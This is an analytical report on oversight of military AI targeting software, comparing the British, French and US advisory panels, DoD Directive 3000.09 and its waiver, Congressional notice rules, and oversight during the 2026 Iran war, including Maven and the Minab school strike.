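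It is much harder to tell what the panel added. The ministry may have changed its drafts heavily after members' comments, or hardly at all. The American principles, which came out two years earlier, cover much of the same ground, so officials could have written something similar from those alone.

Publication of the minutes is a clearer case of members getting what they wanted. At first the ministry had not decided when to disclose that the panel existed, and the panel's terms of reference ruled out publishing minutes. Outside members repeatedly asked for openness. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023) describes their requests, which appear in documents the campaign group obtained under freedom of information law. The following month Lincoln told the panel that the ministry now wanted to publish minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence's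 *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). By September 2024 the ministry was doing so routinely.

Members had been asking for openness for some time before the ministry gave way. By September 2023, campaigners had obtained the documents and a parliamentary committee had begun asking questions. The members probably helped, but outside pressure seems to have been decisive.

No similar evidence links the panel to a particular system. The obvious candidate is the Digital Targeting Web, which RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026) describes as a "superstructure" connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. Retired general Richard Barrons, a co-author of the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July 2026 that it would support decisions by ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. That makes it a national-scale decision-support system. Neither set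 of panel minutes from 2025 mentions it.

The ministry does not appear to have published minutes of a twelfth meeting. By autumn 2026 it had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). Drone Wars opposes the military use of AI and reads the change of name as a downgrading of ethics. That may be right, but a group with better access and more frequent meetings could be an improvement, and its membership and terms would settle the question. The timing is clearer evidence for Drone Wars' reading, since the same article reports that ministers gave a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls.

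In August 2026, Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI systems, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the armed forces deploy AI, which an advisory panel can recommend but not impose.

By contrast, the British government's 2026 panel on responsible AI in civil government, run by the Government Digital Service (GDS), has an independent chair and 14 external members. A defence panel could not be quite as open, because it would have targeting secrets to protect, but an outsider with a security clearance could still chair it.

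### France's Defence Ethics Committee

France created a standing Defence Ethics Committee in January 2020 under Florence Parly, then armed forces minister. The minister appoints its 18 members, who are a mix of civilian and military. The first chair, Bernard Pêcheur, was a senior member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The vice-chair was General Henri Bentégeat, chief of the defence staff until 2006. Few people would call him an outsider, though he had been retired for so long that he may not count as "affiliated" with the military either.

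Unlike the British panel, the French committee was chaired by a civilian jurist, Pêcheur, who didn't run the ministry's AI programme and wasn't responsible for delivering a strategy. The committee also produces formal written opinions, which the ministry has published, so readers can compare them with the policy that followed. The British minutes mostly list unattributed remarks.

In April 2021 the committee gave its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. It distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which could set or change their own mission without human control, from partially autonomous ones, which make some decisions within limits a commander has fixed. It advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons because they would break the chain of command and offer no assurance of complying with the law of war. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under conditions, including human control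 over the mission's objectives and limits on when and where the weapon could operate. It also wanted research on autonomy to continue.

The government accepted this advice, and French diplomats used a similar distinction in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. But the main conclusion did not require the minister to change her position. Parly had already said publicly in April 2019, before the committee existed, that France would not let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. The committee gave that position better reasons and more precise terms. Its permission for partial autonomy also protected the programmes the armed forces were most likely to want.

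The opinion did not tell the minister to abandon a cherished project, which would have been a harder test. The central line it draws, at full autonomy, also does little to restrain decision-support AI. Software that nominates the rocket warehouse as a target and leaves the attack to a commander is far from fully autonomous, however little time the analysts have to check it. The format of a standing committee with a civilian chair and written reasons does carry over.

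### The Pentagon's principles and their edits

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts, drafted the American principles for military AI after Pentagon leaders asked for them in July 2018. Over the next 15 months the board interviewed more than 100 people, held public listening sessions and ran two practical exercises with experts from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and universities (US Department of Defense, *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines*, 2019). At a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, its members unanimously approved five principles, under which military AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

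The board's chair, Eric Schmidt, was the former chief executive of Google, and another member, Milo Medin, was a Google executive. Medin at least counts as affiliated, because Google had worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI.

Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted the principles in February 2020. All five headings survived, but the text beneath them changed. The board had written that things "should" happen, and Esper's version said that they "will", which is firmer. Other edits went the opposite way:

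| Principle | Board's text, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Personnel remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Governable | Humans or automatic controls can shut down systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | The department can shut down systems showing unintended behaviour |

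The omission of "outcomes" matters most for targeting. An analyst who follows the rules while relying on bad software may have used it responsibly, which leaves open who is responsible for any resulting deaths. The adopted text no longer explicitly mentions responsibility for outcomes, but it does not exclude it, and the law of war still applies.

The US Defense Innovation Board's AI principles are still the best example of an advisory board influencing military AI. Outsiders wrote most of the policy, and the Department of Defense adopted it within four months. The board had no say in how the principles were then carried out. That was left to officials, including those on an internal Responsible AI Working Council.

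### Balance on paper

American advisory boards work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which has no close equivalent in the British panel's terms. The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform. It also calls for safeguards to prevent special interests, or the official who appoints the members, from inappropriately influencing the advice.

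Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the balance requirement, because Congress never defined balance. The law can still work when a board is extremely lopsided. In 2020 John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The government was eventually allowed to release the commission's report, but only with a notice about the violation. The case did not concern defence, but a panel on targeting software made up entirely of officers and arms suppliers would invite the same challenge.

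The act does much less to protect members once they are appointed. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's new defense secretary, ended the terms of all the advisory board members whom a secretary could remove and suspended the boards for a review. He had some reason to, because in its last weeks the first Trump administration had replaced experienced members with political allies, including the campaign advisers Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie. But Austin's order also removed members whose expertise no one had questioned, including those of the Defense Innovation Board.

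Pete Hegseth, defense secretary in the second Trump administration, again removed the boards' members in April 2025 and later shut several of the boards. Seck (2026), in *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*, calls this a purge. Two administrations with little else in common have both assumed that the secretary may dismiss the advisers. An adviser who wants to keep the seat has to consider how the current secretary, and perhaps the next one, will react to the advice.

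In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named 15 people to the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy. sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026) lists them, using the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department. The chair is Robert Lighthizer, President Trump's trade representative from 2017 to 2021. Other members include Charles Richard, a retired admiral who led US nuclear forces until 2022, and Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm has backed the weapons maker Anduril. An investor in a supplier may gain more from Pentagon spending than many of its employees do. Several members have spent their careers in politics or political writing and may have no defence ties, but they still aren't independent, because the secretary can remove them.

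Hegseth himself chairs the Homeland Defense Board, which was announced in September. According to Seck, the vice-chair is an assistant secretary of defense, two deputy assistant secretaries have seats, and each military branch supplies one civilian and one officer. If that means the department's five branches, these members, including Hegseth, fill 14 of at most 20 seats. Hegseth or his deputy picks the rest. The founding documents nevertheless cite the need for "independent, and external peer review" as the reason for the board.

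The board advises on defending US territory and has no special role in AI targeting. Its design would be troubling for any panel meant to check a defence secretary, because the person receiving the advice also chooses the advisers and runs their meetings. Such a board may help the services agree with each other, but it is not external review in any ordinary sense.

### Access, candour and early influence

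Defenders of advisory panels make a serious argument that a panel without a veto learns more, and may achieve more, than a board with one. They say officials who fear a veto will bring in lawyers and show a board as little as possible. If officials keep the final say, they can more safely share rough drafts, admit doubts and listen while a policy is still easy to change.

The record best supports the claim about early influence. Advisers in Britain and the United States influenced the principles before they became policy, and the French committee helped define which weapons its government would renounce. It is far easier to persuade a ministry to write "users must be able to disagree with the software" into a policy than to stop a finished system that gives users ten seconds to disagree. However, the advisers had this influence while governments were setting general principles. In October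 2021 the chair of the British panel said that work now had to turn from principles to implementation, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). Four years later, members were largely discussing how to revise the presentation of the principles.

British members met senior officials and saw unpublished drafts, which few academics or campaigners do. But the full minutes from 2025 record no examination of a named targeting system, its error rates or the logs of its use. Members may have done some of this in meetings on other subjects, or between meetings. Still, they routinely had access only to policy and the people who wrote it, which is not enough to judge whether a system works.

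The weakest argument for secrecy is that it protects candour. If members spoke freely only in private, routine publication should have made them cautious, yet the December 2025 minutes contain criticism of both the government's defence review and the panel's own schedule. The minutes do not attribute remarks to individuals, so a ministry can publish what members said without revealing who said it. The Defense Innovation Board debated and voted in front of an audience. Officials may well be franker when nobody is taking notes, and published minutes can't show whether they are. But a panel could hold closed sessions on classified systems and still publish its recommendations, its dissents and the ministry's replies.

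Time pressure would expose a different weakness, which is that the panels' review is not required. The British panel did not meet for nine months during a peacetime reorganisation, and a US secretary of defense can remove all the boards' members with a memo. In both cases, the systems keep running and no official has to sign a waiver.

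## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and its waiver

The Pentagon has a review that can stop a weapon, which none of the advisory panels could do. Its rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued in 2012 and the department last revised in January 2023. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before fielding. If the officials withhold approval, the directive's flowchart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

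Everyone who takes part in the review works for the government, and the directive doesn't cover most decision-support software. Still, the review is a rare published example of prior approval for military AI, and it can be waived in emergencies.

### Which weapons need approval

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets by themselves. The policy requires senior officials to review these weapons unless an exemption applies.

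The largest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. An operator must be able to stop these weapons, and they may target only equipment, not people. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment.

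A weapon that has passed review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. For example, a drone approved for attacking tanks in open desert would need a new review if a unit wanted to use it against lorries in a town.

This rule, like Buchan's for legal reviews, is harder to apply to software that engineers keep retraining. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that small changes to training data can significantly change how a model behaves, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. It recommends that military lawyers and operational advisers work inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. That could save time, but the companies would decide whether to use the advisers, so it could not replace a review that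 has the power to refuse approval.

Laboratory research and field experiments need no senior approval. But the directive counts any operational use, even of a prototype, as fielding, so a service cannot avoid review by sending an experimental weapon to the front.

### What the officials must verify

Formal development begins after the preliminary design, before the Pentagon has committed most of the money. At that point, the officials judge a design and a set of plans, and before fielding they judge evidence from tests.

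| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have confirmed this, with the actual controls, training and procedures |
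| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| AI ethics | There are plans to follow the department's principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
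| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

In the first round, the officials must also verify that the weapon will break off an attack or ask its operator for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. They must check that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second round, they check that trained operators can easily understand the controls and know how to switch functions off.

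These are good questions, and many would suit the software that nominated the rocket warehouse. A board could ask whether analysts understand what the screen shows them and whether anyone would notice if the data changed. But the directive leaves officials a great deal of discretion in judging the answers. It sets no maximum error rate, defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not specify how much human judgement is "appropriate".

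### Three vetoes, no independents

All three officials must approve a weapon, so each holds a veto. Each official's Banzhaf power is 25%, because a vote is decisive only when both colleagues vote yes, one of four possible combinations. Suppose each official approves with probability 0.9, like the affiliated members in the earlier example, and votes independently. A weapon then passes a round about 73% of the time, compared with 97% if two votes were enough.

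The default is also cautious. The directive gives the officials no deadline, so any of them can hold up a weapon by not deciding.

Two of the three officials are civilians, but none is independent. The under secretaries are political appointees who work for the defense secretary, and the vice chairman is the country's second-highest-ranking officer. The president nominates all three and can dismiss them. They are therefore unlikely to vote independently on a weapon that the secretary or president badly wants, and in those cases three vetoes add little to a single one. The separate vetoes may matter more for an ordinary programme, where the policy official might worry about allies, the acquisition official about a supplier's test results and the vice chairman about the safety of troops near the weapon.

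The 2023 revision created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to help the officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". Its members come from the three under secretaries' offices, the general counsel, the chief AI office, the operational testing office and four parts of the Joint Staff. The directive limits membership to federal employees and serving members of the armed forces, which rules out a professor or campaigner like those on the British panel. The testing office is the most likely source of unwelcome evidence, but it is also part of the department.

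A service or agency can also ask the working group for advice on whether a weapon needs senior review. A service that confidently classifies its own weapon as semi-autonomous does not have to ask.

### The waiver

Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The deputy secretary, a civilian political appointee who ranks above the under secretaries, decides alone. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts, and it does not require the deputy secretary to hear from an official who opposes the weapon.

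An official's veto holds only if nobody requests a waiver or the deputy secretary refuses one. For example, if the under secretary for policy rejects a weapon before fielding because the tests were poor, a vice chairman who wants the weapon can immediately request a waiver.

The waiver shifts most of the voting power to the deputy secretary. Four other officials are involved before fielding: the three who must approve the weapon, and the under secretary for research and engineering, who has no vote at that stage but may request a waiver. They can be for or against the weapon in 16 combinations. The deputy secretary's choice decides the outcome in 13 of them, or 81%. It makes no difference in the two combinations where all three approvers are in favor, or in the one where all four officials are opposed and nobody requests a waiver. Each approver's chance of deciding the outcome falls from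 25% to 19%. This assumes that every supporter would request a waiver and that the urgency test never blocks one. A conscientious deputy secretary might apply the test strictly, but people outside the department could not easily tell.

The waiver lifts the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but the directive's other requirements still apply. The service that wants the weapon must test it realistically, obtain a legal review, and design it to allow appropriate human judgement. That service is mainly responsible for meeting these requirements, and senior officials outside it no longer have to confirm that it has. The waiver is separate from the work of the Barrier Removal Board, a Pentagon body that clears obstacles to AI projects.

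Very little is known about how the Pentagon has used either the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for any that did. By January 2023 officials were telling campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. No waiver appears to have become public. The review apparently never had to decide on a weapon in at least its first seven years, so there is little evidence of how well it works as a check.

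### What Congress must be told

Since December 2025, the law has required the defense secretary to tell Congress about waivers. Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, created this duty by adding a Section 130g to Title 10 of the US Code. Title 10 now has two sections with that number, and the relevant one is titled *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*.

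The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing of any waiver "not later than 30 days after the date on which the waiver is issued". The notification must explain why the waiver was needed, describe the weapon or technology involved and give the waiver's "anticipated duration".

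It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The law also applies to waivers under "any successor directive," so the Pentagon cannot avoid the duty by replacing Directive 3000.09.

Congress is notified of a major arms sale beforehand, but it is notified of a waiver only after the decision, and possibly after the weapon has been in combat for a month. Section 130g gives the committees no power to end the waiver, so they would have to rely on hearings, funding or new legislation. It also does not require anyone to publish the notice, though most of its contents should be fit for publication.

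Another gap, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, is that the secretary must state how long a waiver should last but does not have to tell Congress if it runs longer. They recommend a new notice for every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. Otherwise, a waiver issued for one battle could become the weapon's permanent authorisation with little attention from Congress.

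A 2024 law also requires the Pentagon to report to the committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including those that received waivers. An earlier provision, set out in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), requires the secretary to brief the committees on any change to the directive, also within 30 days. Members of Congress may therefore know much more about the review than the public does.

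### Where targeting software falls

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it normally does not cover a program at headquarters that analyzes drone footage and nominates the rocket warehouse for analysts to consider. The program does not need approval from the three officials, so there is no requirement to waive and Congress receives no notice under Section 130g.

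Different rules apply if engineers build the same software into a weapon. Suppose it runs on an armed drone, highlighting and ranking suspect lorries, and an operator picks the one to attack. This arrangement fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes tools for "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets". The software must then meet the directive's standards for testing, clear controls and legal review, but it is still exempt from senior review because the operator selects the target.

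If the operator only gives the drone a profile of the lorries, as in the earlier example, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The operator has described a class of targets without selecting any, and the directive specifically excludes choosing a general class, or a particular model of tank, from its definition of operator selection. Senior review is required unless a defensive exemption applies. It is also required if the drone usually waits for the operator but has a mode in which it is meant to attack without waiting. Commanders may not modify a weapon in the field to work this way without prior approval.

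The distinction depends only on whether an operator selects the target, not on how carefully. An operator who has 20 seconds to choose among highlighted lorries and always takes the top one has formally selected every target. A tester could object to this arrangement under the directive's standards for training and controls, but the three officials would not have to review it. Automation bias, the main worry about decision-support AI, is therefore most likely to do harm in systems that are exempt from senior review.

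*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. This wider definition would not necessarily bring decision-support AI before the three officials. If an operator still made the final selection, the system would be semi-autonomous, and the Pentagon could field it without senior approval. The Pentagon would also have to narrow the exemption for semi-autonomous systems.

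### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update of the directive. The defense secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the new version, and must review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable. Its instruction on the directive stresses respect for the chain of command but does not mention the senior review or the waiver, so the secretary could keep both, weaken the review or abolish it and still comply.

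No new version of the directive appears to have come out by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September. Unless the Pentagon has changed the directive without publishing the change, the review and the waiver work as they did before.

The same memorandum ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. That policy could matter more for decision-support software, because it would apply whether or not the software counts as part of a weapon.

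A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed rewrite. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting American access to bases. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons and by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, a problem the 2023 directive barely addresses.

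Several senators have tried to put safeguards into law, where a defense secretary could not remove them by reissuing a policy. Coons and Reed (2026) introduced a bill on how the department reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and AI. Schiff proposed design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in *S. 4697* (2026). Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

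In July, Basumallik and colleagues found considerable differences between the House and Senate drafts of that bill. The House draft would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the human responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft set much more detailed standards but did not directly address the waiver, so it was unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one. A detailed law could add to this uncertainty if it required a review without specifying who may waive it in an emergency.

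### Defenders and critics

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, said while preparing it that the directive's fundamental approach "remains sound", according to Breaking Defense. He has since left the department. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that he is not very worried about the new rewrite because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first, and that he supports a law that would keep humans central to decisions about force. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, welcomed the 2023 revision. He said that the old directive required a review without explaining how to carry one out, and that the revision explained how.

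The argument from reliability is good when a faulty weapon endangers the side using it. Officers do not want a drone that might attack their own vehicles, and they will complain about one that does. They have less direct reason to notice when software repeatedly mistakes bread vans for rocket carriers in an enemy town, particularly if nobody investigates afterwards.

Critics say the directive was never meant to restrain much. Mary Wareham, a founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and that it made autonomous weapons easier to develop. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, was troubled by the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. Kallenborn pointed out that a robot dog carrying supplies could have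 an autonomous cannon without senior approval and could fight a tank formation it met. The weapon may officially target only equipment, but firing on a tank also endangers its crew.

These criticisms focus more on the exemptions than on the waiver, probably rightly. A waiver at least requires a named official to make a decision and the secretary to explain it to Congress, whereas an exempt weapon needs only a record in its acquisition file of why it is exempt.

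The waiver could still become a serious loophole in a long war, when almost any new weapon can seem urgent. The directive could limit each waiver to 90 days, after which the weapon would need the three approvals to stay in use. Troops would get the weapon just as quickly, and the officials would have evidence from combat as well as tests.

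## Pentagon AI oversight during the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces were using AI targeting software that Directive 3000.09 normally doesn't cover. Oversight fell mainly to a Pentagon programme called Responsible AI. The programme aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, and to get soldiers to adopt them sooner by giving soldiers reason to trust them.

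The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the programme, on 14 October 2026. The report describes a loose arrangement in which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes and oversees the guidance, and the armed services and defense agencies carry it out.

### A council without a charter

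The Responsible AI Working Council, founded in May 2021, is where officials from these organisations work out shared problems. GAO found that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other things, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The council resumed meeting about six months before the war, but in October 2026 it still had no charter, so no document set its members' duties or how often they had to meet. GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

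The lapse began in the last months of the Biden administration, so the Trump administration's dislike of "barriers" can't fully explain it. The meetings probably stopped because nobody was required to hold them and the people involved had more urgent work. Britain's panel was inactive for nine months in much the same way.

The CDAO also lacked staff. It had authority to fill ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but GAO reports that it had filled only three by February 2026, the month the war began. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill more during a reorganisation. By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials believed the real number was higher. Each of the three employees therefore had at least 126 uses to cover, compared with about 38 if all ten posts had been filled.

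In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one use of AI. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or had started to. However, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified any operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

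GAO acknowledged that ten cases can't represent 378, and the respondents did not include Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign. But Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two written answers that describe problems any reviewer of targeting software would face. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, where most targeting work happens. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

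### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up seven flagship projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

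Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". His list of blockers includes testing and evaluation, certification, and the authorisations software needs to run on military networks. He ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements".

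Nearly all the American safeguards described so far, including the AI ethics principles and the Responsible AI guidance, are department policy. Read literally, the strategy lets the board waive any of them. It might also let the board waive Directive 3000.09, although that directive gives its own waiver authority to the deputy secretary. Hegseth did not specify who sits on the board, how many members must attend, or how long a waiver lasts. He also did not require the board to tell Congress or the public about its waivers. The board's purpose is to get software into use, and the strategy does not assign any member to raise objections.

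The under secretary who sets up the Barrier Removal Board has also supervised the CDAO since August 2025. Before that, according to GAO, the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. The CDAO has always both promoted and overseen AI, so its roles conflicted before the move. Even its Responsible AI Division had instructions to speed up adoption and streamline policy barriers. But disputes between the people testing a system and the people fielding it could previously go straight to the deputy secretary. Now the under secretary, who is responsible for clearing barriers, can settle them first.

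Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that he made a similar argument to senators in the spring, when he listed "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage. The argument has some merit. Commercial models improve quickly, so a slow review can leave analysts with software that makes more mistakes than its replacement would. Units that try a tool in realistic conditions and report back within days may also find faults that a laboratory would miss.

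The argument works best for faults that users can see. An analyst notices at once if the software crashes or mistakes a tank for a tree. But if the software lists the wrong building, the strike may at first look like a success. The strategy requires officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission, but it doesn't explicitly require them to count mistaken targets. It also calls for the latest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, which would leave a review board very little time to test each one.

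The main legal criticism is that officials can change or suspend most of these safeguards without asking Congress. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent by an advocacy group to the two armed services committees, complains that the department can rewrite its standard for human judgement at any time. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), said the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such directives. The Barrier Removal Board makes this criticism more pressing because Congress can protect a safeguard from the board only by enacting it into law. Although the board can't waive the law of war, it could waive the tests that would show whether a system is reliable enough for a commander to use lawfully.

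### Suppliers' limits

AI companies' usage policies forbid certain uses of their models and can act as an outside check on military AI. The strategy was written to remove them. Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

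Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reached a crisis in February. Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards it had proposed for its contract. The department designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. In October, Bot Mutiny reports, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation. Claude was still used in the war. Multiple sources familiar with US operations told CNN's Sean Lyngaas that tools like it had sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders.

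The Pentagon reasonably objects to limits set by suppliers. AI companies are unelected, and no army wants a contractor to switch off its software in the middle of a campaign. A supplier also earns money from the customer it is restraining, which makes it a poor substitute for an independent board. But the "any lawful use" terms take away the company's say without giving one to anyone else outside the department. Pentagon lawyers decide what is lawful, and little law deals specifically with decision-support software.

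### Maven in the first days of the war

The main American targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of the drone-footage programme that Google once worked on. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

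The most specific official account came out in an unrelated lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to Maven workflows that helped to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. That rate is alarming, but it doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target, because many analysts work in parallel and an opening bombardment draws on target lists that officers may have spent years compiling. Maven's accuracy is also hard to judge from outside. In early tests it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its score fell to 30% in snow. Those results are too old to be a good guide to the version that analysts used in Iran.

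### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). Iranian authorities said that at least 175 people died (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

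The Pentagon has published no findings from its inquiry, and what is publicly known comes from leaks, starting with a report in The New York Times (2026) on 11 March. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry said that the United States was responsible for the strike and that Central Command officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account, attributing the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

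The school building had once belonged to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base that American forces were attacking. According to a legal analysis on Just Security, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target in 2026.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. When a reporter asked him about the preliminary findings, he said, "I don't know about that." In a letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026) on 8 October, dozens of House members complained that the department still had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation. Central Command had appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command and promised to share the results with Congress. That gives the officer some distance from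 the commanders involved, but the officer still belongs to the department under investigation, which also decides when others may read the findings.

### What part AI played

On 12 March, 121 House members asked Hegseth about the strike and the protection of civilians. Their questions about AI, quoted by Common Dreams, included whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked it. The department replied that an investigation was under way.

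In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the deadly strike on a school in Minab, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

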